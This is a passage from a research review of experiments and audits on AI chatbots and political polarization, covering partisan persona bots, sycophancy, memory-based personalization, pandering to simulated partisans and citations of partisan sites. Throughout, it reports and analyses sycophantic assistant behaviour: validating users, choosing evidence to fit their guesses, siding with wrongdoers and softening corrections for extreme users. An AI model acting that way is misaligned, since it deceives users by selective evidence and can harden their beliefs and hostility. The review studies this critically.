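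A larger problem is that the study had no neutral control, such as a chat about pets. If the agreeing inparty bot increased its users' affective gap by 3 points, then the two disagreeing bots had roughly no effect, and the agreeing outparty bot reduced the gap by about 2 points instead of 5. If the agreeing inparty bot changed nothing, the other three reduced the gap by the amounts in the table. Participants also rated the parties before the chat, but a simple before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as in the second study by Lira Luttges and colleagues. Kim and colleagues defend their baseline by arguing that most political talk is with people who share one's party and views. That makes the comparison realistic, but it can't show whether a given bot is better than no conversation.

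The two outparty bots can be compared without that baseline. The one that agreed left people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party than the one that disagreed. This may understate the effect of agreement, because only the disagreeing bots had instructions to correct misperceptions. Their system prompt described how people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other, with examples such as Republicans who accept human-driven climate change. The same instruction complicates the result for the disagreeing inparty bot, whose users may have cooled towards their own party because they learned that it was divided, rather than because someone on their side disagreed with them.

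The effects also differed by party. The agreeing outparty bot reduced the gap by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans. The disagreeing inparty bot reduced it by 5.1 points among Democrats, with no significant effect among Republicans. Since the three-arm study by Lira Luttges and colleagues included only Democrats, there is less evidence that these conversations work on Republicans.

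### How quickly the warmth fades

The fifth study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, in May 2026, tested whether the warmth people feel after talking with a partisan bot lasts. It assigned 1,104 Democrats to talk for five minutes with either a Republican bot or the pet bot, and 84 percent of them returned a week later. The table shows its result alongside those of the other experiments that followed up with participants. The experiments used different comparison groups, so the rates of decline are only roughly comparable.

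| Conversation | Outparty warmth straight afterwards | Outparty warmth later |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect day with an opponent, by video | +9 | No effect after three months |
| The 2020 election with an opponent, by text | +6.2 | +4.5 after three days |
| Environment with a Republican bot | +9.8 | +1.0 after a week (not significant) |
| An issue of one's choice with an agreeing outparty bot | +4.3 | +0.5 after a month or more (not significant) |

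The Republican bot's standardized effect fell from d = 0.46 to d = 0.05, so about 11 percent of it remained. The researchers also report more favourable estimates. Many Democrats rated Republicans at or near 0, which makes averages a poor summary, so they also compared people's rank order and found that about a fifth of the effect remained. When they combined this study with a follow-up of the three-arm study, the effect after a week was d = 0.12 overall and d = 0.26 among the more extreme half of partisans.

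The evidence for a lasting effect on the most extreme partisans is weak. The researchers hadn't planned the combined analysis in advance, and in the fifth study, their planned test of whether the effect was larger among more extreme partisans was not significant.

The bots' effects on beliefs may last longer than their effects on feelings. A month or more after their conversations, participants who had talked to a disagreeing inparty bot still saw their own party's supporters as further from their own position, by 3.9 points out of 100, but all the effects on warmth had disappeared. Each of these experiments tested a single conversation, and Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that a bot, unlike a stranger on a video call, is available again the next day. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would build lasting warmth.

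### Whether an artificial partisan misrepresents real people

One objection to these chatbots is that they speak for millions of people who never agreed to it and may misrepresent them. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared language models' predictions of how Democrats and Republicans answer survey questions with their actual answers. Nearly all the models exaggerated the differences between the parties, and they did so more than people given the same task.

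That seems to conflict with the finding that a bot improved Democrats' beliefs, but the two results are compatible if accuracy depends on the topic. Democrats were so wrong about Republicans' environmental attitudes that even a bot that exaggerated those attitudes improved their beliefs. On an issue where users already judge their opponents fairly well, the same kind of bot could make their beliefs less accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured their bots' accuracy only on the environment, so the accuracy of their immigration bot is unknown.

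A bot can also mislead by being too agreeable. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the agreeing outparty bot always took the user's side and began by saying that many people in its party held the same view. Afterwards, users thought the other party's supporters were about 11 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. The researchers had no data on what real partisans thought about each user's issue, so they couldn't tell whether users' perceptions had become more or less accurate. If a Republican bot told a Democrat that many Republicans shared her wish to abolish private health insurance, she might like Republicans more because of a false belief about them.

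Users rated how accurately each bot represented its party. They put bots whose opinions didn't fit the party below the midpoint of the scale and bots with predictable opinions above it. Seeming atypical may limit a bot's effect, because contact theorists think that people extend their feelings about one person to a whole group only if that person seems typical. Someone who sees an agreeable Republican as an exception can like him and still dislike other Republicans.

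The bot's manner raises a similar problem. In the later studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, the bot was warm and self-critical, and it was better company than many real partisans or many of the user's own friends would be. People who expected someone similar in a real conversation might have been disappointed. The fourth study measured whether people chose a real conversation, but not whether they liked their opponents more or less afterward.

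The best remedy is probably to base the bot on real people. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest calibrating it with survey data. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built a bot from a recorded discussion among Chinese students in Japan, so that its statements could be traced to what those students had said. Japanese students then worked together on a task while consulting either the bot or a document containing the same material.

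Attitudes improved in both groups, with no statistically significant advantage for the bot. Its users found it hard to picture the individuals behind its collective voice. The study involved students from two countries, so its results may not carry over to political parties. But it suggests that accuracy alone won't make a group's representative seem like a person.

A chatbot that speaks as the average supporter of the other party would have trouble conveying how much real supporters differ from one another. In one of the human chats from the aversion study, a Republican agreed with a Democrat that immigrating legally is harder than people think, then added that this view wasn't popular with other Republicans.

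### Correction or surprise

Lira Luttges and colleagues think their bots worked mainly by correcting misperceptions. As evidence, they cite a language model's scores for 4,012 conversations. On five-point scales, the outparty bots scored about 1.5 points higher than the pet bot for contradicting stereotypes, but only 0.35 higher for friendliness and 0.25 higher for empathy. However, the scoring rules gave the lowest mark for contradicting stereotypes to any bot that didn't represent a group, so the pet bot was bound to score badly. The comparison is therefore little help in explaining why people warmed to the other party.

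The results within the second study are more informative but mixed. Democrats whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to become warmer, with a correlation of 0.22. Republicans showed no such link, yet they warmed by 3.5 degrees. If that gain was real, something other than better information must have caused much of it.

Kim and colleagues instead propose expectation violation, in which people judge a stranger by party label until the stranger does something that doesn't fit, and then rethink the label. This explains why an agreeing opponent warmed people more than a disagreeing one, and why a dissenting ally cooled them towards their own side. Expectation violation can work even if the surprising opinion is rare in the party, whereas correction works only if the bot brings people closer to the truth.

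In practice the two accounts overlap. A bot that speaks as a Republican and expresses concern about waste both corrects and surprises a Democrat who thought Republicans didn't care about it. An experiment could separate the two accounts by including one bot that is accurate but predictable and another that is surprising but unrepresentative, but none of these studies did.

Neither account fits the perfect-day conversations well, because people warmed by 9 degrees without being told to discuss policy. Older research on contact suggests a third explanation. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite a pooled analysis which found that contact reduces prejudice more by lowering anxiety and raising empathy than by adding knowledge. They suggest that a bot removes the fear of being judged, which would let people benefit from the kind of political conversation that fails between humans.

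The contrast with human conversation is weaker than they imply, because it relies on Santoro and Broockman's null result. Rossiter and Carlson found a gain of 6 degrees when human strangers discussed a bitter election. The closest direct comparison is Walter's immigration trial, where the AI had a better effect on feelings than human opponents did, but that bot didn't speak for a party and the humans were paid to persuade. A bot's clearest advantage is still that some people who wouldn't talk to an opponent will talk to it.

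The effect of repeated conversations depends on why they help. If they correct users' false beliefs about the other party, the benefit could last as long as the new beliefs do, and accurate survey figures might achieve much of it without a chatbot posing as a supporter. If they work by surprising users, each conversation should help less than the one before, because a user who has talked to five reasonable simulated Republicans will expect the sixth to be reasonable too.

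## Chatbots that agree with the user

The chatbots described so far mostly argued with people or spoke for their opponents, usually because researchers hoped to reduce polarization. Ordinary assistants tend to agree with users too readily, which could increase polarization. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with or validates the user whether or not that is warranted. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes tests of three older models on mathematical and medical questions, in which about 58 percent of interactions were sycophantic. Users are sometimes right, so not all of this agreement did harm.

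### Why assistants agree

Assistants agree with users partly because of how developers train them. Human raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write answers that model scores highly. The procedure doesn't distinguish between answers raters like because they are right and answers raters like because they are flattering. If raters favour agreeable answers even slightly more than those answers deserve, training rewards agreement.

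People seem to favour chatbot replies that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated replies that took their side 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than replies that didn't. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's researchers concluded in 2024 that human preferences probably help explain sycophancy.

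Ratings are unlikely to be the only cause. A model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request for support, or continue a conversation in the way that best fits what the user has written. Training a model to be friendly can also contribute. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) added wrong beliefs to factual questions ("I think the answer is X") and counted how often a model switched from the correct answer to the user's wrong one.

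However, commercial pressure doesn't push chatbots towards ever more agreement. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users noticed that it endorsed almost anything, including risky business ideas (LaMontagne, *AI Sycophancy*). In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Their participants enjoyed an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less than an ordinary one, so existing assistants may already agree with people about as much as people like.

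### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the assistant chooses its evidence. Any harm that follows therefore need not be due to the user's vanity.

In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence, tells the assistant and asks for more. An honest assistant ignores the hypothesis and draws an example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws an example from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The user treats either example as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule:

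new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a Democrat wonders how many Republican voters are hostile to immigrants. She considers only two possibilities, 70 percent or 30 percent, and the truth is 30. She starts out 60 percent confident in the higher figure (odds of 1.5 to 1) and asks the assistant what individual Republicans have said. Each hostile remark multiplies her odds by 70/30, or about 2.33, and each friendly remark divides them by the same amount. The table shows how confident she would be in the higher figure after a typical set of ten remarks.

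| How the assistant picks remarks | Hostile | Friendly | Her final odds | Her confidence in the 70 percent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From voters as they are | 3 | 7 | 0.05 to 1 | 5 percent |
| To fit her hypothesis | 7 | 3 | 44 to 1 | 98 percent |

The second assistant could have told her nothing false. All ten remarks could be genuine, because the problem is how the assistant selected them. She may not have to state her hypothesis, because researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' politics more when they could infer those politics from the conversation.

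Suppose 100 people start where she did, and each gets one remark from the sycophantic assistant after proposing a figure. Sixty propose the higher figure and 40 the lower one. On average, 54 people get a hostile remark (70 percent of the 60 plus 30 percent of the 40) and become 78 percent confident in the higher figure. The other 46 get a friendly one and drop to 39 percent. Average confidence across the group is still 60 percent, so the group is no nearer the truth. But if people keep proposing the same figures and getting remarks that match them, about 60 will end up almost certain that most Republicans are hostile, and about 40 almost certain of the opposite. An assistant could polarize people this way even if it had no political leaning.

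United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which each validation also leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, so the belief itself becomes more extreme.

Batista and Griffiths' result depends on the user trusting the evidence. If the Democrat knew that the assistant chose examples to match her guess, she would expect seven hostile remarks whichever figure was true, so she should stay at 60 percent.

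Batista and Griffiths tested their model with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were, and the chatbot gave them more sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
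|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5 percent | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1 percent | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4 percent | +9.5 |
| No instruction about choosing | 5.9 percent | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and both left people more confident. Random sequences produced the most discoveries, about twice as many as deliberate contradiction, which suggests that unbiased samples helped people more than being contradicted did. The confidence figure for the random group is less reliable than the others because 16 percent of that group gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

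Batista and Griffiths tested people with a rule about even numbers, which nobody's identity depends on. They think the effect could be weaker in politics, where people hold firmer views, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence on political subjects.

### Agreement about guns, abortion and health care

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested agreement on political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, sets out the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, in one of four versions:

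- A validating bot had instructions to affirm the participant's view on gun control.
- A challenging bot had instructions to question that view and open the participant to other perspectives.
- An unprompted bot discussed gun control with no special instructions.
- A control bot talked about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third also used Claude and Gemini, and dropped the unprompted bot.

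Iyer reports that the validating bot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging bot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation, and it also reduced certainty. Unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. In the number puzzle, by contrast, an ordinary chatbot misled people as much as a confirming one. Perhaps developers have trained assistants to give both sides on gun control but not to be even-handed about number sequences.

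People who talked to validating bots also became more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People enjoyed talking to validating bots more than challenging ones and consistently chose them. They also considered the validating bots unbiased and the challenging bots highly biased, so users' opinions would be a poor test of whether an assistant is fair.

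The third experiment separated flattery from information. Some validating and challenging bots supplied facts for their side, while others only affirmed or disagreed. People who talked to the validating bot ended up more extreme than those who talked to the challenging one when the bots supplied facts, but the two groups didn't differ when the bots supplied none. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on whether the bot validated them. This fits Batista and Griffiths' model well, because the change in opinion came from the choice of evidence. An assistant that stopped praising its users but kept selecting facts to suit them would be less enjoyable to talk to and probably almost as polarizing.

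The polarization in these studies is in opinions. Rathje and colleagues' abstract covers attitudes, certainty, self-image and views of the chatbot, and neither Iyer nor Hedrih mentions any measure of feelings towards the other party. More extreme opinions can't substitute for that measure, because ideological divides can grow while hostility falls, as they did in a study of Reddit, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate* (2026).

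### Whether disagreement worked less well here

The effects of bots that argued with people in earlier experiments look much larger than this 2.28-point fall mainly because those experiments used different scales and comparison groups.

Hruschka and Appel's shift of 0.3 points on an 11-point scale equals about 3 points out of 100, close to the 2.28 that Rathje and colleagues found. Both studies used a chat about a nonpolitical topic as the comparison. Walter's 0.39 points on a seven-point scale equals about 6.5 out of 100, but his comparison group talked to a bot that validated them. The comparable figure from Rathje and colleagues is the difference between the validating and challenging bots, about 5 points.

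Differences in participants and instructions could easily account for the rest. Hruschka and Appel let people argue about the issue on which they were most extreme, and Walter excluded anyone at the midpoint, so participants in both studies had more room to moderate. Walter's bot also had a list of fact-checked arguments for one position, while the challenging bot had only a general instruction to open people up to other views. Americans have also probably heard most of the arguments about guns and abortion many times, which is less true of aid to Ukraine.

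Effects on feelings are harder to compare. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, a blunt bot and a courteous one moderated opinions equally but had very different effects on warmth. People thought the challenging bots were biased, which may mean those bots seemed blunt. If so, they could have moderated opinions while making people dislike their opponents more.

### When biased advice still narrows differences

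Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the fear that ordinary sycophancy pushes people apart. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to invest, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted the opposite. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence, but it didn't leave people detectably further apart than no chat did.

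One possible explanation for this is that people can learn objections even from an assistant that mostly agrees with them. Someone who had thought of no objections to her plan learns three if she hears five arguments for it and three against. People may also discount advice that they expect to flatter them, as the Democrat in the example would if she knew how the assistant worked. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less.

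These results are compatible with those of Rathje and colleagues. In both, an ordinary assistant didn't make people more extreme, and an instruction to be more agreeable pushed them in that direction. They differ in that the strongly validating bots in the political experiments made people more extreme than a chat about pets did. Partisans may be less willing to discount evidence for their own side than someone choosing an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann measured decisions, so their results don't show whether people felt any warmer towards those who leaned the other way.

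### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied how often chatbots agree with users about disputes between people, which are closer to hostility than policy opinions are. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

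Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effect of such replies. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The supportive chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

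After the live chats, people who used the supportive bot rated themselves about 1 point (25 percent) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10 percent) less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people were presumably less attached to their own version of events. In an exploratory analysis of the messages people wrote to the other person, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after supportive replies, compared with 75 percent after critical ones.

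These judgments did not detectably change when the assistant used a colder, more machine-like tone or when people knew the reply came from an AI. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain their effect. As in the political experiments, what the assistant leaves out seems to matter more than its tone.

These experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from supportive bots hardening people and how much from critical bots softening them. A later experiment with 1,099 people suggests that criticism may explain much of the difference. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report that one sycophantic conversation about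 a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. But blame isn't the same as willingness to apologize, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other.

### Three weeks of being understood

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly studied how an agreeable assistant changes people's experience of other people. In one of their studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

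A longer study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The AI groups had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

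The difference in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory. But three weeks of use is much closer to real life than one conversation. The study also casts doubt on one result from the political experiments, because people who used the sycophantic version were no more likely than the neutral group to rate themselves above average.

In a final study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

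### From a friend to the other party

None of the experiments on personal conflicts tested partisan hostility. Their findings might still apply to politics because a user describing a partisan grievance, like one describing a quarrel, tells one side of the story while the other side is absent, and the assistant can either explain the other side's perspective or leave it out. Many Americans hold mistaken beliefs about the other party's voters, so leaving out those voters' perspective could preserve dislike that accurate information might have reduced.

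There are also good reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to feelings about the other party. Someone who quarrels with a friend has a relationship to repair and a person to apologize to, but most people have neither with the other party as a whole. Someone who already rates that party near 0 on a feeling thermometer can't rate it much lower. The findings about human company are even less directly relevant, because participants had in mind friends, partners and relatives, who often share their politics. Finding conversations with those people more tiring wouldn't necessarily reduce contact with political opponents.

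*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* is the closest test that measured warmth towards the parties. People felt warmer towards their own party after talking to a bot from that party that agreed with them on policy than after talking to one that disagreed, but they were not detectably colder towards the other party. They also enjoyed the agreement. Compared with the same-party bot that agreed, they rated their satisfaction 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale when a same-party bot disagreed, but only 0.3 points lower when a bot from the other party agreed.

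But that bot agreed with opinions about issues such as the economy or gun policy, whereas Cheng and colleagues' bots took the user's side against a particular person. The political equivalent would be an assistant that agrees when a user complains that her uncle is a fool for voting Republican, or that all Republicans are fools. None of these experiments measured how that kind of agreement affects users' feelings about the other party, though it is the kind most likely to worsen them.

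## Personalized and partisan answers from deployed assistants

Researchers instructed the validating and challenging bots to behave as they did, but assistants on the market can give slanted answers for other reasons. They may adapt an answer to what they have stored about the user, or they may favour one party with every user because of how a company built them or which websites they draw on. Researchers audit assistants for slant by asking them political questions and examining the answers. These audits can't show whether slanted answers change anyone's feelings about the other party, because they don't study the people who read the answers.

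Most audits send their questions through an API, a programming interface that bypasses the ordinary app, so the model works without the app's standing instructions or its memory of earlier conversations. Early work on personalization supplied the missing information by hand. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, for example, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation, which real users seldom state before asking about an issue such as tariffs. This year, Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that no study had directly tested how personalization features affect the presentation of news and its sources.

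### Asking the same question four times

Researchers at Princeton University tested this in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections and reported the results in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

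Participants told the researchers their party, their ideology and how they felt about each party, but the extension never passed this on to ChatGPT. Any adaptation had to come from earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on even if the user never asked it to remember anything. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how a model can build an implicit, often stereotyped picture of a user from such details.

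The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition is necessary because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. Suppose one person's answers differ in slant by 0.7 points when memory is on and when it is off. Memory seems to have made a large difference. But if two answers with memory off also differ by 0.6 points, most of that difference is chance, and memory accounts for only 0.1:

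effect of memory = average difference between an "on" answer and an "off" answer − average difference between two "off" answers

Memory might make the answers more erratic without pushing them in any particular direction, which would also increase the distance between "on" and "off" answers. The second answer with memory on makes it possible to check for this, because the two "on" answers would then differ from each other more than the two "off" answers do.

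Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers withheld the memory setting from both.

### A small lean towards the user's side

The slant of two answers differed more when one was written with memory on and the other with memory off than when both were written with memory off. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The Center describes this as more partisan slant, but it shows only that memory changed the slant, not in which direction.

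In a separate estimate, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations (a little under 0.1 points) towards the participant's own side when memory was on. If the shift is the same for both parties, memory widens the gap between the answers a typical Democrat and a typical Republican get to the same question by less than 0.2 points.

The answers seem to have differed in what they emphasized. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. The finding on tone matters most for affective polarization, because the experiments on X changed feelings by adding or removing hostile posts. An answer that dwells on the cost-of-living plans of the user's preferred candidate is slanted, but it needn't express contempt for the other candidate's voters.

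Others have found assistants more likely to take sides. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini and others tended to favour certain parties when asked whom the user should vote for. The results may differ because the testers worded their questions differently or tested different products.

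AI judges are less of a problem for comparing answers with memory on and off than for measuring how slanted ChatGPT is overall. A judge that rates everything half a point too Republican makes the same error in both conditions, so the error cancels out. But a judge might rate an answer differently if it showed signs of personalization, such as a mention of the user's job. It is also unclear whether human readers would notice a shift of a tenth of a point, or be affected by one they didn't notice.

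The audit may understate overall personalization. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, so the "off" answers were not completely impersonal. However, the lean towards the user's side was statistically significant only at the p < 0.05 level, in a sample of 160.

The Center also calls its analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. In an earlier version, quoted by Tameez (2026) for Nieman Lab, answers with memory on were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Nine days later, the Center's summary mentioned no substantial difference in sources.

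### Simulated partisans who keep arguing

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure. In January and February 2026, the researchers had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek play American partisans in conversations with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok. It played five personas, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers ran every combination of persona and tone 100 times, on immigration, elections and vaccines.

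In *AI Pandering*, simulated partisans argued at length for their ideology but never stated it. According to the abstract, the assistants converged on the partisan's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational partisans.

The two audits differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Princeton audit | *AI Pandering* |
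|---|---|---|
| Who asked | 160 people, through their own accounts | A DeepSeek model playing five personas |
| What the assistant had to go on | Whatever it remembered about the person | A sustained political argument |
| Who judged the answers | Two AI judges without the memory setting | The DeepSeek model, which ended the chat with a codeword |
| Main result | Answers 0.10 standard deviations closer to the user's side | Agreement in 60 to 90 percent of conversations |

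One main result is an average shift in slant and the other is a share of conversations, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

Persistence alone can produce a high rate of agreement. The DeepSeek model had instructions to persuade the assistant, and to stop once it had succeeded or concluded that it never would. If an assistant had a 15 percent chance of giving way in each round, it would give way in about 80 percent of ten-round conversations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). It would give way only 15 percent of the time to people who ask a single question about the Senate race.

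The codeword is also a lenient test, because the simulated partisan decided whether it had persuaded the assistant, and some of its claims were easy to accept. The mainstream conservative believed that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties. The mainstream liberal believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. An assistant could agree with both without contradicting itself or adapting to anyone, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove pandering.

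Bisbee and colleagues got better evidence by asking identically worded questions after the political conversations. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it in more than 85 percent of its replies to centrist and liberal personas, but in only about 60 to 70 percent of its replies to the most extreme conservative persona. The other replies typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT did not adapt in this way when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, or about the main cause of global warming. It seems to adapt its answers to the user's politics when it can hedge without saying anything false.

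That kind of hedging could plausibly affect hostility. People who think the other party wins with illegal votes have a reason to resent it, and a soft correction may reduce that resentment less than a firm one. But software played the user in these conversations, so there were no feelings to measure.

The adaptation extended beyond politics. The assistants recommended different news outlets and authors to different personas, and ChatGPT suggested health-food restaurants far more often to the progressive activist than to anyone else. The researchers think the cause may be stereotypes in the training data rather than political intent.

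### Between the laboratory and the real user

Bisbee and colleagues say their estimates should be read as upper bounds, because the simulated partisans expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. To see whether something similar happens with real users, they analysed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models.

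The researchers counted partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker," and scored each speaker from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). For each additional point in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32. The link held among users discussing the same topic and was stronger (0.42) across conversations by the same person.

This shows that assistants echo real users as well as simulated ones. But echoing a word is a weak form of agreement, since people also tend to repeat each other's terms to keep a conversation going. The WildChat users were unusual, since many had sought out a free, open version of ChatGPT to test its limits. The researchers found 39 who called themselves liberal and only 3 who called themselves conservative.

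The two audits suggest that the size of the lean depends heavily on how the person uses the assistant. Someone who asks an occasional factual question probably gets about the same answer as everyone else, while someone who argues a grievance for half an hour may well end up with an assistant that takes their side. The second kind of use is more worrying, given what selective evidence and one-sided support do to users' opinions. Nobody has published data on how many people use assistants this way and how hostile they were beforehand. The Princeton researchers asked participants how they felt about each party before the test, so they may be able to show whether the most hostile users get the most slanted answers, but their published summary doesn't report this.

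### Partisan websites behind neutral summaries

An assistant's answers can also pick up a slant from the pages it uses. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested this for the midterms with "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reproduces the main findings.

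The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2 percent of 168 answers. A chatbot identified a cited site as partisan in only one answer. In 7.7 percent of all answers, these sites were the only sources named in the text, though a list at the end included other links.

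ChatGPT did worst, with 70.8 percent (17 of 24 answers), and Grok did best, with 29.2 percent (7 of 24). With only 24 answers from each of the seven chatbots, the ranking of those in between means little.

The overall 48 percent rate doesn't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts built their questions from the sites' own coverage. A voter who asks about something the sites ignored won't be sent to them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini (Novaknown, *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites*, 2026). But other reporting supports the basic finding. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's responses picked up sites of unknown origin that target important House races, while Google's products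 avoided promoting them.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers in NewsGuard's test and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. The analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish more often, not because the chatbots are politically biased. The Princeton audit found no substantial difference in sources when memory was on, so supporters of both parties may be getting a similar mix. Democrats would then read more of their own side's views, while Republicans would read more of the other side's views in answers presented as neutral.

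It isn't obvious how either would affect hostility. Judging by the feed experiments, the effect depends less on the sites' leaning than on how often they attack the other party's voters and how much of that hostility remains in the chatbot's summary. NewsGuard counted citations but did not measure how hostile the answers were or how they affected readers.

### Assistants that lean the same way for everyone

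Some assistants favour one side whoever is asking. In June 2026, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test of the models behind several of them. A reporter put political questions to each model and recorded whether its answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the percentages:

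| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80 | 3 | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Gab (Arya) | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| xAI (Grok) | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Google (Gemini) | 7 | 0 | 93 |

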